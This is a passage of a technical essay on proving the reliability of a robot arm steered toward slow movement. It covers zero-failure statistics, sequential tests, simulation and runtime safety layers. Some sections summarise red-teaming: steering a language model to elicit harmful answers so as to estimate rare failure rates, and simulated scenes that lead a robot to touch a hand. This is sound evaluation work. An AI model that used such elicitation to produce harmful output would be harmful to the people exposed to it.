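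p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The behaviour statement for the slow arm allows a late delivery in 1 carry in 100, a breach of the speed limit in 1 in 10,000 and an unacceptable outcome in 1 in 100,000. Supporting the first claim would take 300 carries without a late delivery, which is less than a day at 400 carries a day. The second would take 30,000 carries without a breach, or 75 working days, and the third would take 300,000 carries without an unacceptable outcome, or about three years.

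Good systems can also fail this test. An arm that fails once in 200 carries has half the failure rate that a 1% limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 carries without a failure. The owner can plan a longer test that allows one failure, since 473 carries with at most one failure also support a claim of 1%. The owner must choose this plan before the trials start.

### What the formula assumes

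The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 carries use ten toy positions 30 times each, and the position alone decides whether the arm drops the toy. The engineers then have only ten independent results, and the limit is 26% instead of 1%. Tests of a new behaviour are prone to this problem because they often take place in one week, on one arm and bench, with the same lighting and camera calibration.

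It also assumes that the trials resemble real use. For an established product, engineers can sample from logs of customer use. A new behaviour has no such logs, so they have to guess the mix of toys and instructions. The early trials also keep people out of the arm's reach, so even 300 carries without a failure give no upper limit on how often the arm will hit a hand.

Finally, nothing may change between trials. This rule is hard to follow when an engineer can alter a steering strength or a prompt in seconds after each failure. Restarting the count after every change is not a strict safeguard if the engineers can restart as often as they like. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and none of the fixes has any effect. Each new test of 300 carries has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so in ten tests there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show none.

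*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and assuming the fix changed nothing, is more conservative than restarting the count. With the 473-carry rule, a failure on carry 50 would mean 423 more carries, compared with 300 after a restart. If the failure comes after about carry 173, though, restarting requires more. A change to a steered network can also make it worse, so a cautious reviewer would apply whichever rule requires more trials.

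### Choosing the best strength and proving it on the same trials

Suppose engineers try eight steering strengths with 30 carries each, and the arm's true failure rate is 10% at every strength. Each strength has a 4% chance of a clean run, but the chance that at least one of the eight has a clean run is 29%. If the engineers pick that strength and read its limit from the table, they will wrongly claim a failure rate below 9.5%. They will make this mistake 29% of the time, although the method is meant to mislead them at most 5% of the time.

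If the engineers cannot run 30 new carries at the chosen strength, they can divide the 5% error allowance by eight, which raises the limit from 9.5% to 15.6%. The number they divide by has to include everything they tried, including layers and groups of neurons.

### Stopping early

Robot trials are slow, so engineers like to look at the results as they arrive and stop once the answer seems clear. With an ordinary test, each extra look is another chance to mistake a lucky streak for a real difference. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) simulated repeating a standard test after each trial and found that it gave false positives more often than the 5% it was set to allow. A *sequential test* corrects for repeated looks, so engineers can check as often as they want.

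The version in *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) resembles a series of bets that a new policy is better than an old one. The engineers start with a stake of X = 1. They run each policy once, score both runs between 0 and 1, and multiply X by

1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that they fix before seeing the scores. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The engineers can therefore stop and declare the new policy better as soon as X reaches 20. With ξ = 0.5, eight pairs in which only the new policy succeeds are enough if the old policy never wins one, because 1.5⁸ is about 26. Snyder and colleagues report that the method needs up to 70% fewer trials than tests of a fixed size, partly because it can use partial credit for unfinished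 tasks.

Sequential tests need fewer trials when the policies differ more. In the 2025 experiments, two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials, and sequential tests would have shown which was better after about 20 trials of each. Two other robot models put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, and the tests could not show which was better.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several policies at once. This would suit a comparison of steering strengths, although the best of eight strengths may still be unsafe. The method concentrates trials where they are most likely to settle a comparison, and it limits the chance of any error in the ranking. It needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other rigorous methods.

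Early stopping also cannot reduce the number of failure-free carries needed to approve an arm. A test that approves an arm after m carries without a failure will approve one with a 1% failure rate with probability 0.99ᵐ, which falls below 5% only when m reaches 299. Early stopping can, however, end a hopeless test sooner, as the endoscope team did after 16 failures in a row.

### Failure rates too low to test

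*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how much testing is needed when a failure could kill. Its example is a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

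Engineers could also find and fix faults, then extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, makes a similar calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour. If deaths did occur, estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a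 few million miles could be enough for them.

The slow arm falls between these cases. Ten identical arms could complete 300,000 carries in 75 working days, but someone would have to put the toy back after each carry. Changing the steering strength on day 74 would waste most of that work.

### Credit for earlier evidence

These calculations treat the trials as the only evidence. In a Bayesian analysis, an assessor starts with a degree of confidence based on other evidence and updates it with the trials. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a cautious form of this for self-driving cars. The assessor only has to state a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value ε. Many sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the least favourable one. After n trials without a failure, the probability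 that the rate is no higher than p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The table applies this to a claim that the arm fails at most 1% of the time, with ε set at 0.1% and a required final probability of 95%.

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 0.1% | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 479 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs fewer than a third of the 300 trials in the standard calculation, while one who is undecided needs slightly more than 300. The comparison is loose because the two calculations use "95%" differently. In the standard one, it means that an arm with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a run with no failures, not that the arm is 95% likely to be below the limit.

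The method is only as reliable as the starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on sources such as simulation, verified safety components and the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. They warn that when trials produce few or no failures, an unjustified starting assumption can largely determine the result.

An untrained behaviour has little of this evidence. Even a good record for similar systems may not be enough. A message in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* gives the example of aircraft. Most large airliners have turned out to be safe, but a regulator has to decide whether a particular new type will be an exception. Steered robot arms don't even have a comparable record. For a product's history to count as evidence, the railway signalling standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation for the most demanding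 uses, at least two years' experience, and detailed records of even minor changes, according to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015).

The owner might offer the base arm's trials as the earlier evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much old trials count when the surroundings change but the system stays the same. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter for a self-driving car. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper leaves changes to the system for future work.

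For the slow arm, the corresponding belief would be that steering has not made the arm more dangerous. The new trials are supposed to test this, and the side effects of steering in language models give little reason to assume it.

Simply pooling old and new trials is worse. If the base arm completed 1,000 carries without a failure and the steered arm failed 5 times in 100, the pooled failure rate is 0.45%, even though the steered arm's rate is 5%. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) describes the general problem that engineers' estimates take longer to reach the new system's true rate when they have more data about the old system.

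The owner can more reasonably claim credit for parts that the steering doesn't change, such as a well-tested speed limiter in the controller. But tests of the limiter give no reason to expect fewer dropped toys.

### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

Engineers also search for failures directly, as with the difficult instructions for the kitchen robot. One serious failure may be enough to refuse approval, but the share of trials that fail in such a search is not the failure rate in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) add in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find failures too rare to matter and miss others by testing the wrong inputs.

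A search can yield a rate if engineers know how much more often it produces each case than ordinary use does. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this by using activation steering as a testing tool. They steer a language model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample k answers from the steered version, and calculate

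estimated rate = (1/k) Σ (probability of the answer without steering / probability with steering)

where the sum covers only the harmful answers. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less probable without steering. The estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred ordinary samples would probably contain no harmful answer at all. In their tests, the estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

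Their results also show that testing one answer per question can miss harmful behaviour. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. An innocuous rewording of one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

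The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable way to recognise harmful answers. It can also miss kinds of failure that the steered version rarely produces. For a robot, engineers can weight starting conditions, like kinds of instruction, by how often they occur in real use, but for a new behaviour they have to guess those frequencies.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

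A language model may answer a few hundred test questions safely and then misbehave somewhere in a million real ones. Jones and colleagues try to predict this from the test questions alone. Even if the model answers a question safely once, it has some probability p of giving a dangerous answer to the same question. They measure p for every test question, convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. If the extremes follow a common statistical pattern, the highest score rises by the same amount each time the number of questions grows tenfold, so they can fit a straight line and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

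For example, suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, and on a straight line it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions. The forecast is therefore about 1 in 460 for the riskiest question in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000.

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 questions to estimate the risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, such as a recipe for chlorine gas, rather than of every answer that would give the same information. Across the tests of the riskiest question, about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

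The forecasts assume that the test questions come from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues suggest using past questions or a small public trial, and acknowledge that attackers may change their questions in response to the model. Engineers can test a newly steered model on questions from the base model's users, but people may ask it for different things once they discover what it will do. Engineers would also have to measure every p again, because steering can change rare answers as well as common ones.

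The method is even harder to use on a robot. A language model can calculate the probability of a given sentence in one pass, but each carry by a robot gives only a success or a failure. Estimating a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure from a single starting position would take thousands of carries, and the forecast needs such estimates for many positions.

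## Using simulation in place of physical trials

A simulated arm can complete 300,000 carries without anyone having to put the toy back, and it cannot injure anybody. Simulation also feeds the results of each command back to the policy, unlike the offline replay that misled the endoscope team. The difficulty is the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between a system's performance in simulation and its performance on real hardware.

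Robotics teams use two main kinds of simulator. A physics simulator calculates movements from equations and draws the camera images. A *world model* is a neural network trained to predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions.

### Where the gap comes from

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, list many sources of the gap, of which four matter most for a robot arm:

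- **Appearance.** Simulated images often lack realistic shadows, lens effects and sensor noise, so a policy may fail to find an object that it would recognize on a real table.
- **Contact.** Real fingertips and toys deform, and a grip can alternate between sticking and slipping. Most simulators treat objects as rigid and simplify the forces between them.
- **Friction.** It varies with speed, is hard to measure and changes as parts wear.
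- **Delay.** Simulated motors typically respond at once, while real motors, sensors and communication links all lag.

Engineers can measure some of these effects and add them to the simulator. *Beyond Binary* (2026), a study of robot hands, did this for the delay of the touch sensors and the behaviour of the motors. But it had to leave out the sideways part of the contact force, which matters when an object starts to slip, because the simulator's values for it were unreliable.

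Aljalbout and colleagues define the gap in performance separately for each policy:

gap = |average score in simulation − average score on the robot|

In the same simulator, the gap between simulated and real performance can be small for a policy that pushes buttons and large for one that carries slippery toys.

### Ranking policies and predicting a failure rate

Developers often use simulators to choose the best of several policies, which only requires ranking them correctly. Someone deciding whether to approve a policy needs to know its failure rate. Suppose three policies succeed 60%, 70% and 80% of the time on the robot, and 75%, 85% and 95% of the time in simulation. The correlation between real and simulated success rates is 1, but the simulator predicts a 5% failure rate for the best policy, which fails 20% of the time on the robot.

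Recent world models rank policies well. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies, and *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 for three policies on four tasks. The first result comes from giving the world model each policy's sequence of actions, so the policies did not have to react to the generated images.

World models also tend to predict success when an action would fail. They may show a missed grasp as a successful lift, partly because, as *ProWorld* points out, successful demonstrations contain little evidence about what happens when an action fails. In tests by *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline world model predicted a success rate of about 18% where the true rate was 10%. An improved model reduced the average error from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1. It ranked the results well, but an error of 7 points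 is far too large to check a limit of 1 late delivery in 100 carries. The "true" rates also came from a physics simulator, so the errors against a real robot could be larger.

Physics simulators have similar limits. In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues built simulated copies of real scenes from short videos and compared them with 600 real runs. The average correlation was 0.83, but they acknowledge that the simulator needs much more work to match absolute performance. They also had to train each policy further on simulated images before the results were reliable enough to rank policies. That extra training would be a problem for the slow arm because it changes the weights. The simulated policy would no longer be the one the owner plans to use, and the neurons chosen for steering might have a different role.

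Jain and colleagues also tested the policies on LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks that several of the steering experiments used. Nearly all succeeded 90% to 95% of the time, although their performance on real robots ranged from poor to good. A success rate from LIBERO is therefore weak evidence of how often a steered arm will succeed in use.

Realistic video is not a good reason to trust a world model. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 324,000 short simulated segments and found that following the robot's actions accurately over long runs mattered more than visual realism. Automated scoring can also be wrong. In examples from *RoboWorld* (2026), a scorer gave high marks to runs in which the scene had hardly changed.

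### The Veo study

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, December 2025) reports a test of a world model against a real two-armed robot. The model is a version of the video generator Veo 2 adapted using robot recordings. It takes the current images from four cameras and a sequence of commanded arm positions, and generates what the cameras would show next.

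Researchers compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy in simulation and in real trials, using five tasks such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box. The tests used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including misspelt and foreign-language instructions, and each simulated run had a real counterpart. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low.

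Choromanski and colleagues then edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, small or large soft toys as distractions, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. They recreated these scenes physically for comparison. For the policy version that did best in the ordinary tests, the simulator correctly predicted that the unfamiliar objects would reduce success most and the soft toys least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86.

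They also report a *mean maximum rank violation* of 0.06. For each condition, they find the largest difference in real-world performance between it and any condition that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it. They average these differences, so a perfect ranking scores zero.

Both figures are based on very few conditions. With only four conditions, two unrelated sets of numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.86 about 7% of the time. The simulator was also less informative for comparing five policy versions on unfamiliar objects, because all five versions did badly and there was little difference between them to detect.

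The study also used the simulator for red teaming. The team generated scenes in which neither the picture nor the request alone revealed the danger. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways when the team recreated these scenes with props.

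These examples show that a simulator can find real hazards before anyone is exposed to them. But Choromanski and colleagues do not report a rate of unsafe behaviour or how many real hazards the simulator missed. They acknowledge that it has trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

Each run also lasted only eight seconds, while the slow arm may take 20 seconds to deliver a toy. The model generates video from commanded positions, so it seems poorly suited to revealing when a motor fails to reach them.

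### Correcting simulated results with paired trials

A biased simulator can still reduce the number of real trials if engineers measure its bias. A statistical method called *prediction-powered inference* does this, and Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots under the name SureSim. Engineers draw many starting conditions at random from the operating domain and run them all in simulation. They then choose some of these at random to run on the robot too. In its simplest form, the estimate is

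estimated success rate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

Each f is a simulated result and each Y a real one, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. The first sum covers N trials run only in simulation, and the second covers n paired trials.

Suppose the simulated arm succeeds in 85% of 2,000 trials. In 50 paired trials, the simulated arm succeeds 42 times and the real arm 39 times. The correction is (39 − 42)/50, or −6 percentage points, so the real arm's estimated success rate is 79%.

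The correction removes the simulator's average bias but adds uncertainty of its own. If the true success rate is 80%, 50 real trials alone give a standard error of √(0.16/50), or about 0.057. Now suppose the simulator and robot disagree in 10% of trials, evenly in both directions. The difference Y − f is then +1 in 5% of trials, −1 in 5% and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.10. With 2,000 simulated trials, the standard error falls to

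√(0.10/50 + 0.16/2,000) ≈ 0.046

which is what 77 real trials would achieve. But if they disagree in 20% of trials, the standard error rises to

√(0.20/50 + 0.16/2,000) ≈ 0.064

This is worse than ignoring the simulator, and equivalent to discarding 11 of the 50 real trials. Running more simulations would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the paired trials. Even with unlimited simulation, the standard error would be 0.063.

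Engineers can limit this loss by multiplying every simulated result in the formula by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 removes the simulated results, and a weight of 1 leaves the formula unchanged. The best weight is about 0.67 when the disagreement is 10% and 0.37 when it is 20%.

| Disagreement | Real trials only | Full correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
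| 20% | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.053 |

In practice, engineers have to estimate the weight, and a few paired trials may not be enough to do this well. Badithela and colleagues tested a related weighting method and found that its confidence intervals could become less reliable as they added simulated trials. To limit the harm that a poor simulator can do, they calculate one interval with the simulator and one without, and divide the permitted error between the two.

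SureSim was tested on a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate, using about 120 different objects. With 60 paired real and simulated trials and up to 700 further simulations, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. For a version of the model π0, the reduction was more than 20%. In another test of π0, with easier starting positions, there was no reduction. The robot's average score in that test was 0.98 out of 1, and the simulated results had almost no correlation with the real ones. The differences between paired real and simulated results varied twice as much as the real results did.

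This last case is closest to a safety claim. A robot that rarely fails leaves little variation for a simulator to predict. If the robot fails in 1% of trials, the simulator helps under the full correction only if its results differ from the robot's in less than about 1% of trials. A simulator that predicts the right number of failures but in the wrong trials would differ in about 2%.

Chance alone can also make simulated and real outcomes differ. If every carry has an 80% chance of success, and random events in the simulator are independent of those affecting the robot, even a perfect simulator's outcomes will differ from the robot's in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of trials. Badithela and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same random seed for both runs and averaging simulated runs from 20 slightly different positions.

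Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Binary Success: A Diagnostic Meta-Evaluation Framework for Fine-Grained Manipulation* that a simulator-based correction reduced the spread of three estimates of the model π0.5's success rate from 11.5 percentage points to 2.6. Each estimate used 20 paired trials, and the simulator and robot disagreed in 19 of the 60 pairs. With that much disagreement, each estimate's expected standard error is about 12.5 points with the correction and 10.7 without it, so the smaller spread was probably luck.

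### Betting on the next real trial

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, use simulators only to decide how much each real result should count. They keep a bank of simulators with different settings. Before each real trial, they use the bank to bet on whether the result will be above or below the current estimate. The size of the bet is

b = λ × |m − τ| / v, up to a maximum of 1

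where m is the bank's average prediction, v is its predicted variance, τ is the current estimate and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how boldly to bet. The new estimate is the average of the real results, weighted by their bets. Simulators that predict well gain influence over later bets.

Mahboob and colleagues also track imaginary winnings. Like the stake in the sequential test for comparing two policies, these are unlikely to grow large by luck. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the simulators are informative, but they do not guarantee an accurate estimate.

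In a test on a real robot arm that moved a small bucket, most of the simulator banks gave a better estimate than a plain average, especially after more trials. A deliberately biased bank did not help, apparently because the formula shrinks the bets as the estimate approaches the bank's prediction, so new results count for less even if the prediction is wrong. Mahboob and colleagues do not yet have a guarantee of how close their practical method comes to the ideal one.

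### Why a new behaviour needs its own paired trials

Suppose the base arm succeeded equally often in simulated and real carries across 200 pairs, so the correction is zero. The steered arm succeeds in 90% of simulated carries but only 70% of real ones, because the real arm sometimes stalls at low speed. The correction from the base arm's pairs leaves the estimate at 90%. Paired trials of the steered arm would show that this estimate is 20 points too high.

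A simulator could plausibly miss stalling. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that the electronics driving real motors can have dead zones near zero speed, where fine movements jitter or fail. The base arm passes through these speeds briefly when it starts and stops, but the slow arm may spend much longer there. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) similarly warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that enters new states or exploits an error in the simulation.

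Before engineers run the new behaviour on the robot, they can check how far it goes beyond the earlier paired trials. They record the range of speeds, contact forces and joint positions in those trials, then run the new behaviour in simulation and count the steps that fall outside those ranges. If the trials covered carrying speeds of 0.3 to 0.6 metres per second, they provide no comparison for a carry below 0.25 metres per second. Staying within the ranges isn't enough for approval, because a speed and a contact force that each appeared in the trials may never have occurred together.

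For the slow arm, the new paired trials might follow these steps:

1. Fix the weights, steering strength, simulator settings and scoring rules. If engineers later adjust the simulator to match the results, they need new pairs for the final correction.
2. Draw starting conditions at random from the operating domain, with a dummy in place of the person. Run each one in simulation and on the robot, with the same toy position and instruction.
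3. Compare speeds, forces, delays and paths as well as success. The simulated and real arms may both deliver the toy even though only the real grip slipped on the way.
4. Run a separate set of difficult pairs, such as the heaviest toy at the lowest speed. These can reveal where the simulator breaks down, but engineers should not include them in the correction without weighting them by their share of real use.

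The difficult pairs need not come from a fixed list. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares ways of choosing the next real trial when at most 100 are allowed. The trials vary in camera position, table height and object position.

For a composed behaviour, the pairs should include the states in which one skill ends and the next begins. For a new instruction, they should include any new objects and movements.

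A small pilot cannot show whether the simulator is good enough. If the simulator disagrees with the robot in 2 of 20 pairs, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%. That range includes both the 10% rate that made simulation useful in the example and the 20% rate that made it harmful. Engineers should therefore plan for a high rate of disagreement or use the two-interval safeguard.

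For rare failures, a simple inequality shows what the paired trials have to establish:

P(robot fails) ≤ P(simulator fails) + P(robot fails where the simulator succeeds)

Millions of simulated trials can make the first term on the right very precise, but only paired trials can limit the second. The rule for real trials without a failure also applies to paired trials, so limiting the second term to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 pairs in which the simulator misses no failure. Simulation therefore does not avoid the three years of testing that the slow arm's strictest limit requires.

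### When paired trials are too dangerous

Nobody should run a paired trial that might crush a real hand. Engineers can use a dummy hand with force sensors instead, but this tests only the robot's behaviour. Simulators usually represent people as simple agents with predefined movements, according to Aljalbout and colleagues. A simulated collision rate is therefore poor evidence of how often a worker will reach under a slow arm.

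Simulation is still useful for finding reasons to reject a behaviour. Engineers can vary friction, weight and delay across all plausible values to find combinations that make the arm unsafe. When Jain and colleagues varied friction and mass by up to 20% and the controller settings by up to 10%, every policy did worse. If the slow arm drops toys at a plausible level of friction, the engineers can test that condition on the bench or exclude it from the operating domain. If it never drops one, that is weaker evidence about its safety, because every simulated run shares the simulator's other errors, such as treating a soft toy as rigid.

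Engineers can also simulate one part of a dangerous event and measure the other. For example, a robot arm's gripper might hit someone's hand. The gripper's movement is easier to simulate before it touches anything, and engineers can check that simulation against the real arm while nobody is in reach. They can then use the simulation to estimate how fast the gripper might be moving when it hits the hand, and measure the force on a dummy at that speed. They should also test higher speeds, in case the estimate is too low.

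Some events, such as a worker snatching a hand away and knocking the robot arm off course, have no safe substitute, so the policy's failure rate in them will remain unknown before deployment. The owner then has to keep people out of the arm's reach or use protection that works whatever the policy does.

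## Limiting harm when the behaviour fails

Proving by trials alone that the slow arm meets its strictest limit would take about three years. The owner can shorten this by limiting what the arm is able to do when the policy goes wrong. A *runtime safety layer* is a separate component that checks, corrects or stops a system's actions while it runs. An arm with such a layer does harm only if the policy and the layer both fail:

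P(harm) = P(policy gives a dangerous command) × P(layer lets that command through)

If the policy gives a dangerous command in at most 1 carry in 1,000, and the layer lets through at most 1 in 100 of those commands, harm occurs in at most 1 carry in 100,000, which is the slow arm's limit. By the rule for trials without a failure, 3,000 carries would support the first figure. For the second, engineers could send the layer 300 dangerous commands, with a dummy in place of the person. The two tests would take about eight working days. Each figure would hold with 95% confidence, so both would hold together with at least 90% confidence.

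The benefit of a safety layer depends on engineers correctly guessing which dangerous commands the policy would give. The policy and the layer may also fail for the same reason, such as a hand that no camera can see.

A safety layer is especially useful for untrained behaviours because evidence about the layer can remain valid after the policy changes, as with the speed limiter in the arm's controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, caution that a layer should increase confidence in a system, not compensate for a lack of confidence in the controller it guards.

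### Keeping an arm inside its limits

Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, added a safety layer called ATACOM to two robot models without changing either model's parameters. It works in four steps:

1. Engineers write each limit as a formula whose value is zero or less when the arm is safe. They cover the critical parts of the arm with imaginary spheres. If a sphere has radius r and its centre is at height z above the table, the formula is r − z ≤ 0. Similar formulas keep the spheres inside a workspace and outside boxes drawn around obstacles.
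2. The configurations that satisfy every formula make up the safe set. From the arm's current configuration, the layer calculates which movements stay inside it. A sphere that has reached the table can slide sideways or rise, but cannot sink.
3. The layer converts the policy's proposed action into one of those movements:

   safe action = drift correction + error correction + B × proposed action

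B is a table of numbers, calculated from the arm's current state, that redirects the proposed action into the permitted directions. The drift correction accounts for movement that would happen without a command. The error correction brings the arm back if something has pushed it outside the safe set. The layer repeats this more often than the policy acts, for example 60 times a second when the policy acts 15 times a second. At those rates, a gripper moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 3.3 centimetres between the policy's actions but 0.8 centimetres between the layer's corrections.

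In the manipulation tests, a Franka arm running π0 put objects into a box. Without the layer, it often hit the table or knocked over obstacles, even when it completed the task. With the layer, every run was safe, and the success rate was about the same on average.

| Task | Success with the layer | Time without it | Time with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a fruit | Higher | 26 s | 24 s |
| Pick up a ball 10 cm from a large box | Slightly lower | 23 s | 30 s |
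| Pick up an object among up to three obstacles | Lower | 22 s | 22 s |

Success rose in the fruit task because hitting the table had been spoiling the arm's grasps.

The other test was air hockey, in which a faster arm has to hit a puck into a goal without striking the table. Tölle and colleagues trained a model called Octo on 500 safe demonstrations and tested versions saved at different points in training, each in 500 simulated episodes. No version broke a limit with the layer, but without it the policy kept breaking them, despite having been trained on safe demonstrations. The layer made little difference to how often the policy scored. In an earlier test on a physical robot, described in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) found that the unprotected policy's violations grew worse with more training.

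500 episodes without a violation support only an upper limit of 0.6% on the violation rate. Any stronger claim has to rest on ATACOM's mathematical guarantee, which assumes that engineers know the safety limits in advance, have an accurate model of how the arm moves and can measure where everything is. In the manipulation tests, the team drew the boxes around obstacles by hand to make them reliable. Steering the policy would not undermine any of these assumptions, but a badly placed camera would undermine the assumption that positions can be measured.

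A larger experiment shows that a layer with a guarantee can still allow collisions. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (*VLPSA*, 2026) ran the model π0.5 among obstacles in 1,600 simulated episodes. Their layer limits how fast the arm may approach an obstacle, and the limit falls to zero as the gap closes. The layer raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, and task success from 49.1% to 55.5%. In one group of tasks, though, success fell from 49.5% to 39.0%. Some runs failed because the policy kept reaching for an object that the layer prevented it from touching.

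The remaining 8.8% of episodes had collisions because the assumptions failed. Some obstacles were out of view, some objects slipped in the gripper, and some contacts in the simulator stopped the arm from following its commanded speed. When the layer protected the arm but not the object it was holding, only 76.7% of episodes were free of collisions. The slow arm's layer would therefore have to treat the toy as part of the arm. It could then keep both inside the marked area, but it would not correct a loose grip.

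### Switching to a simpler controller

In the Simplex arrangement, a complex controller runs the system until a decision module switches control to a simple one that engineers have verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller does not need to do the same job, so for the slow arm it might only brake.

The system has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes *admissible* states, which break no limit, from *recoverable* states, in which the simple controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the car cannot stop in time.

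Suppose the gripper is moving at 0.5 metres per second towards the edge of its marked area, and the brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. The braking distance is

v² / 2a = 0.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.0625 metres

or about 6 centimetres. But the decision module checks the arm only at intervals, and the brakes take time to engage. If this adds up to 0.1 seconds, a faulty policy could spend that time accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. The gripper would cover 6 centimetres and reach 0.7 metres per second, from which braking takes another 12 centimetres. The switch therefore has to come about 18 centimetres from the edge, almost three times the braking distance alone.

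A hand needs a larger margin because it can move towards the arm. In this example the arm takes 0.45 seconds to stop, during which a hand approaching at 1 metre per second would cover 45 centimetres. This increases the margin to 63 centimetres, so an arm that shares a bench with a worker would spend much of the day stopped. If the ordinary controller limited the arm to 0.25 metres per second, the margin would shrink to about 27 centimetres. Steering towards "slow" cannot justify the smaller margin, because the switch has to work even when the steering has no effect.

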